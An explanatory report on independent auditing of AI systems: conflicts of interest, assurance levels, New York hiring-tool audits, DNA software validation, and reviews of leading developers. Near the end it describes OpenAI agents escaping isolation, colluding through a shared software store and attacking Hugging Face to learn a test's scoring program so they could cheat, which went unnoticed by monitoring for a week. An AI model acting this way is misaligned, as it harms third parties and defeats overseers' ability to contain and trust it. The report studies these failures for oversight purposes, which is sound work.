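Suppose the city will buy the housing assistant only if an outside auditor finds that it answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and the true figure is 89%. An honest auditor who tests it on 400 questions has about a 29% chance of getting a score of 90% or more by luck. If the supplier hires three such auditors, each with different questions, and publishes only the best score, its chance of passing rises to about 65%, even though none of the auditors did anything wrong.

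The supplier could also limit the audit's scope. If it asked the auditor to test only with fluent writers, the assistant might score 96%, and a buyer who skipped the test description would think the figure covered everyone.

Another conflict arises when the auditor has also sold the company advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them, and so judges its own work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and therefore has a commercial interest in demand for accredited auditors. But the conflict in the example is real, and financial auditors have long had rules against it.

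An auditor paid only for a favourable report would have an obvious conflict of interest, but a fixed fee doesn't entirely remove it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect future work, or continued access to the company's models, to depend on the findings.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to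 report illegal pollution as legal, and the plants they visited reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the rechecks. Rechecking would also be harder for some AI audits, such as those of political slant, where two honest auditors may disagree.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

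A regulator could adapt the researchers' approach in Gujarat by charging AI developers a levy and assigning auditors from an approved list. This would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. The scheme would require a law and a regulator that knows which auditors are competent, and a developer might have to show trade secrets to a firm it doesn't trust. Public funding would avoid the levy, but auditors would then depend on a government that may want a particular result, especially on political slant.

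Brundage and colleagues call for research into alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, with progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they recommend rules to limit conflicts of interest. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and people who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors should disclose their financial ties and avoid depending heavily on one client.

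These rules are hard to apply in a small field. In other industries, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six large AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many of the people who know the technology best also hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let those who disclose their shares help with audits but not lead them.

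Buyers can solve part of the problem themselves. The housing office could choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee and require in the contract that the auditor publish the result whatever it is. The supplier could correct factual errors in a draft, as long as its comments and the auditor's replies are kept on record. A small office may not have the money or expertise for this. But several cities could share one audit if they use the same system with the same instructions.

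### Qualifying auditors and protecting them

Accreditation means an outside body checks whether an auditor is competent and follows a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with separate qualifications for specialities such as cybersecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. This body would inspect audits, sometimes by having another auditor repeat one with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

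Accreditation takes time to set up. It can also shut out competitors, so established assurance firms have an interest in how strict it is. It could exclude university researchers who have the technical skills but not the certificate. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do limited technical work under an accredited lead.

Uninvited researchers may break a company's terms of service by testing its system, and the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A legal "safe harbour" would protect those who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Hired auditors may need some protection too, because a developer could sue over an honest report that lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that making this protection too broad could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when a system causes harm.

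Evaluators can also work inside a company for months or years, as government examiners do at the largest US banks. This lets them see decisions as the company makes them, instead of reading about them afterwards. But they may come to share the staff's assumptions, so whoever employs them should rotate them and keep control of their pay. This arrangement is expensive and makes more sense for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks than for the supplier of a housing assistant.

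### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out eight principles for auditing the most advanced AI developers. Under these principles, auditors should cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, state how confident they are, have deep but secure access, keep their findings up to date, be independent experts, follow a rigorous process and report clearly.

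Examining the whole company matters because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead readers about its others. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while a version for its own staff has more permissions and fewer filters.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They call the cost estimates "very uncertain."

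| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could say | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | "We reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
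| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access and the right to examine anything | "The company has done no undisclosed training above the agreed size" | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

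An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. For the housing assistant, the auditor could report a score of 92% on 1,000 questions but would have to trust the supplier's statement that residents get the same version that was tested. An AAL-2 auditor would check that statement. Independence rules also become stricter at each level, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor.

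Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and they count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. They considered the two highest levels unachievable at the time, and thought that even with heavy investment AAL-3 might not be ready until early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027.

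Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

The proposal covers accuracy only where errors do serious harm. It gives false medical information as an example of a harmful failure. But when Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with 300 recorded AI incidents, they left out a case of invented citations in a book because the harm was too small. None of the four risk categories is specifically about unequal treatment of groups or political slant. A developer could therefore pass such a demanding audit without anyone checking whether its model gives worse advice to people writing in a second language.

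### Who has the means to evaluate

An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still depend on someone else's computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence. That influence may come from the developer or from whoever provides the computing power, data and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep testing over time.

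The framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority (control over what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (control over the resources the test needs). A research group that designs its own test but runs it on a cloud company's free credits has design authority but only partial infrastructure authority, because the company can withdraw the credits.

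Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure and the rules of the evaluation. Researchers who controlled the design of an evaluation but not its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

That result follows partly from the definition, since an evaluator who can't keep running tests doesn't count as fully independent. The sample of twelve projects is also small and includes only those with enough public documentation. The more informative comparison is with three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, most of whose members are in rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but Adan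 and colleagues found no record of it running a model. The same division of work therefore also occurred outside projects in Africa.

The same thing could happen in the housing audit. A residents' group might write excellent questions in the languages people speak at home, then have to send them to the supplier and accept whatever scores it returns. To check the scores, the group would need its own access to the assistant and enough money to repeat the test after each update.

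### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

- Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and use.
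- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

The auditor therefore checks the company's own controls, not whether the model's answers meet an outside standard. The accord's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems. A company could add others, but it is not required to have anyone test for accuracy or bias.

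The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open the possibility of writing the steps into law later.

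Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed in early December to each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards for the controls they will assess. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

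Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Londono (2026) is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

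### State, European and British rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit or address ordinary wrong answers. New York City has a much narrower law that requires independent bias audits of certain hiring tools.

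Congress has not passed a national equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, contains a part on independent verification.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering both accuracy and bias. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include an appropriate level of accuracy and an examination of the training data for possible biases, though the Act sets no general pass mark. A European version of the housing assistant would probably count as high-risk if officials used it to decide who gets rent support, but it might not if it only explained the rules.

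For most of the uses that the Act lists, however, the provider assesses its own system. An outside "notified body", approved by a national authority, is involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products such as medical devices that already need outside checks. An amendment in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

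Britain has tried to develop the auditing profession without first requiring companies to have their AI systems assessed. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 planned a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that assurance workers need, and an £11 million fund for new methods.

| Rule | Who is assessed | Against what | By whom | Accuracy or bias |
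|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Whether their own controls work | An auditor or evaluator the company partners with | Neither named |
| California's SB 53 | Largest AI developers | Their handling of catastrophic risks | Outsiders, if the developer uses them | Neither, unless the harm is catastrophic |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | The Act's requirements | Usually the provider itself | Both, from December 2027 |
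| UK roadmap | Nobody has to be | Whatever the client and assessor agree | A firm that the client hires | Depends on the contract |

### Whether to require audits now

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies with the most to hide can decline a voluntary audit. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, which would put pressure on developers without a general law. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also proposes third-party audits as part of federal regulation.

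Others doubt that auditors are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations, including audits, that can't work until other things are in place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that building tests that measure what assessors want them to measure is still "notoriously difficult" and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If a law required audits before enough qualified auditors existed, companies might get certificates that meant very little. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

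This objection is much stronger for some audits than for others. There is no agreed way to show that an advanced model will never help with a cyberattack. But a city can already have an outsider check whether an assistant applies written eligibility rules correctly, and whether its error rate is higher for some residents. A legislature could require those narrower audits first.

The cost to small developers also depends on the kind of audit. For a company with $2 million in annual revenue, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 15% of that revenue. Desai, whose company sells such services, agrees that assessments too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and suggests matching the requirements to the risks. The outside test of JobStreet's matching feature took the testers 40 working days. At an assumed rate of $1,000 a day, a similar test would cost $40,000, or 2% of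 the same company's revenue. The company could afford that for one product a year, but much less easily if it had to repeat the test after every update.

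## What completed audits have found and missed

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, so researchers can already study the effects of requiring audits by law. Auditors and other outsiders have also examined forensic software, business chatbots and leading AI developers. Their work differs in what they checked, how much access they had and whether anyone acted on the results.

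### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

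For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law sets no minimum for any of these figures. The law also leaves out age and disability.

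The law calls this a "bias audit", but Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer "disparate impact study", because it measures only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The audit doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would probably do very well.

Gerchick and colleagues also object that the required figures often don't reflect how employers use the tools. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest-scoring applicants, and 150 of those are men. Men then have a 15% chance of an interview and women 5%, a ratio of 0.33.

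Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer needs an audit if a tool's score makes up 40% of a decision and the interview and CV make up 30% each. Swapping the weights of the score and the interview removes that requirement, even though the tool may still keep many people from getting the job.

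It is hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have broken it or may have decided that it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues, who found only 13 audit reports, called this problem "null compliance". Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, but some of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap doesn't measure lawbreaking.

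Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of them and employers post them in different parts of their websites. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, so a job applicant would have little chance of comparing one year with the next.

In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. These published audits may not be typical, because an employer that expected a bad result could have decided that the law didn't cover its tool.

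Missing data is a more direct problem because it can hide a violation of the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. The tool also selected 20 of another 100 applicants who didn't give their sex. If all 100 were women, the tool selected 110 of 300 women, or 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. The real ratio is probably less extreme, but readers can't rule out this worst case from the published summary. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no apparent violation of the four-fifths rule, but that many of the tools could be in violation once they allowed for applicants with missing data.

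The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the review, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that city staff checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. This suggests that the city's checks were superficial, although the 17 are only potential breaches and one audit may have had several.

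The city also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were following the law.

### How an audit of DNA software can meet its standard and still fail

Local Law 144 at least specifies what auditors must calculate. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA and found that a vaguer standard can leave this open.

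The software compares DNA from a crime scene with DNA from a suspect. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the theory that the suspect's DNA is in the sample than the theory that it isn't. When the sample contains several people's DNA, an analyst has to estimate how many and enter that number. A wrong estimate can make the result wrong. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its makers.

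A laboratory has to test such software before using it in real cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover. Its main purpose is to establish limits on use. For example, a laboratory might find the software reliable for DNA mixtures from up to three people but not from five, and then refuse to use it on mixtures from five.

Jin and colleagues compared five laboratories' test reports, more than 280 pages in all, with each requirement in the standard. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory. On that reading, all five reports met the standard, but none used the software's errors to set limits on which samples it could analyse.

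The wording of the standard made this possible:

| What the standard asks for | What laboratories did | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation of the settings that the analyst chooses | Two gave the software the true number of people in each sample | How accurate it is when an analyst has to estimate |
| Tests that "address" accuracy and error rates | Maryland's missed true matches up to 16% of the time and called the performance expected | What error rate would have been too high |
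| "Sufficient" studies | To see whether repeated runs agree, Maryland used one sample and New York City used eight | Whether either number was enough |

Using the true number of people in each sample matters because analysts often estimate it wrong. When New York City's laboratory tested its staff on 40 five-person samples, they underestimated the number of people in 25 of them. The laboratory also assured readers of its report that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but it had not tested whether analysts do.

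The study's best-supported conclusion is that the standard's wording allows a laboratory to comply without doing what the standard is for. The study doesn't show that the five laboratories set out to follow a weak standard, since three of the reports predate it and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. A stricter assessor might also have failed some of the reports. Two members of the research team often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, which gives them first-hand knowledge but also a professional stake in the debate.

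An audit can give false assurance by lending credibility to an inadequate system, a problem known as "audit washing". This can happen without anyone lying. A laboratory can describe its tests accurately, and a judge who hears that it followed a recognised standard may still assume that the tests were demanding.

The laboratories were testing software that they wanted to use, so these were also not third-party audits in the usual sense. In at least one case, the software's developer appears to have done part of the work. According to a memo at the front of Colorado's report, the developer had submitted the summary and the data files, which the standard doesn't prohibit.

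The housing office could make the same mistake. If its contract asked the auditor to "consider" how well the assistant serves second-language writers, the auditor could comply by reporting the assistant's 76% accuracy for that group without comment. The 90% requirement for each language group would make this much harder, especially if the contract also set a minimum number of questions.

### Singapore's pilot with real business systems

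In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It brought together 17 organisations that had AI applications and 16 specialist testing companies. The testers had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application instead of just the underlying model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some with a limited group of users, so most of the tests came after release.

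Each organisation chose which risks mattered most. They most often chose inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers, for 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use, for nine each. They chose unfair bias for only five. One of those was a tool for screening job candidates, which its tester checked with impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, much as New York's law requires. Bias may have been chosen less often than accuracy because most of the applications were for staff and many summarised or searched documents.

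Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks. These worked for general risks, such as toxic language or insecure code, but no public benchmark could test whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. Testers therefore wrote new cases, took them from past records or generated them with an AI model. Testers in 13 of the 17 projects reported trouble finding or creating suitable data.

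Most tests used a few hundred cases, which is too few to rule out a rare failure. It takes about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing companies, suggests that about 10,000 prompts would give that level of confidence, but the chance with 10,000 is only about 63%.

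Testers used human graders and model graders in 13 or 14 of the projects each, often together, with people checking a sample of the model's grades. In nine or ten projects, testers also used fixed rules, which work well when the answer is a date, a name or an amount.

The test at Changi General Hospital shows why it can help to check an application's intermediate steps. The hospital's system reads medical reports, extracts key facts and recommends when a patient should return for a check-up. The original plan was to compare the final output with a doctor's answer. The testing company, Softserve, added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with a list that a doctor had approved, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to find the correct recommendation. If the system recommends the wrong date, these checks can show whether it misread the report or misapplied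 the guidelines. They also need only simple programs, so the result depends less on a model grader.

The pilot's organisers chose not to ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part. The published report is good evidence of how companies test, but without the results it can't show how many of the applications were accurate or whether the testers missed serious faults.

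Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a broader kind of outside review on two tools, one that sorts documents for a large company and one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They examined data and test results, but also interviewed people involved in each system and compared how it was built with a list of good practices. They report early evidence that this method finds problems specific to each system. But they were trying out their own method, so it isn't clear whether another team would find the same problems.

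### Two outside reviews of leading developers

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report and the investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are useful here because the reviewers had unusual access and were open about the limits of their work. However, neither measured how often a model's answers were wrong or whether it treated groups of people differently.

METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was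 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A headline such as "outside reviewer agrees that risk is low" would be accurate but misleading. If METR was right that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same Anthropic safeguards. Similarly, an auditor might believe that the housing assistant is accurate enough and still find that the supplier's 30 test questions don't prove it.

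The Hugging Face investigation began after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could cheat on the test.

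Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they could and couldn't examine:

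| Part of the investigation | What the researchers had | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days, in three visits | OpenAI first planned two days |
| Questions | Seven, including what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it | The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
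| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | No access to the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Publication | A public report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

On their first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. By the end, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

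The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. This is a much more serious version of the problem of model graders favouring their own answers.

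OpenAI's right to remove information seems to have had a limited effect. According to the report's opening statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The company did limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

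The biggest gap came from the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover the breach until a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert staff. That may be the most important fact for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with similar tests, but it comes from the company's own account, which the three investigators had not agreed to verify and didn't see before publication. OpenAI also hired other outside advisers to check key findings, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

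### What changed afterwards

Researchers have published many approaches to AI auditing that they haven't yet applied, so those approaches have had no chance to change anything. In their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Of these, 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review's search ended in November 2024 and left out audits of a model alone, so the proportion could be different for other kinds of audit or more recent work. AI audits also often lack independent oversight.

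New York's audits have made some figures public, but the law doesn't require employers to act on them. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The Comptroller's review had a clearer effect, as the city agreed to most of its recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper, which advises employers, expects more investigations and higher penalties, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. These are promises and predictions, so it is not yet clear whether enforcement will improve.

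The DNA tests have affected which evidence judges admit. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own tests. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with the relevant standards, including one from the body behind ASB 018, in favour of admitting the results. The same kind of test can therefore protect a defendant if it sets clear limits, but it can also strengthen the case against them if the judge treats compliance as proof of quality.

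In Singapore, the companies learned their own results, but the public can't tell whether they fixed anything. The pilot contributed to a draft testing guide, which the authorities opened for consultation.

OpenAI says only that the outside investigation informed its own analysis of the Hugging Face breach. The investigators couldn't say whether the company's planned fixes were adequate, because they had agreed not to assess them. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents attacked a real company during an evaluation.

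A buyer can decide in advance what will happen after a bad result. The housing office's contract could state that if the assistant misses the 90% requirement for any language group, caseworkers will answer that group's questions until the supplier has fixed the problem and the auditor has repeated the test with new questions.
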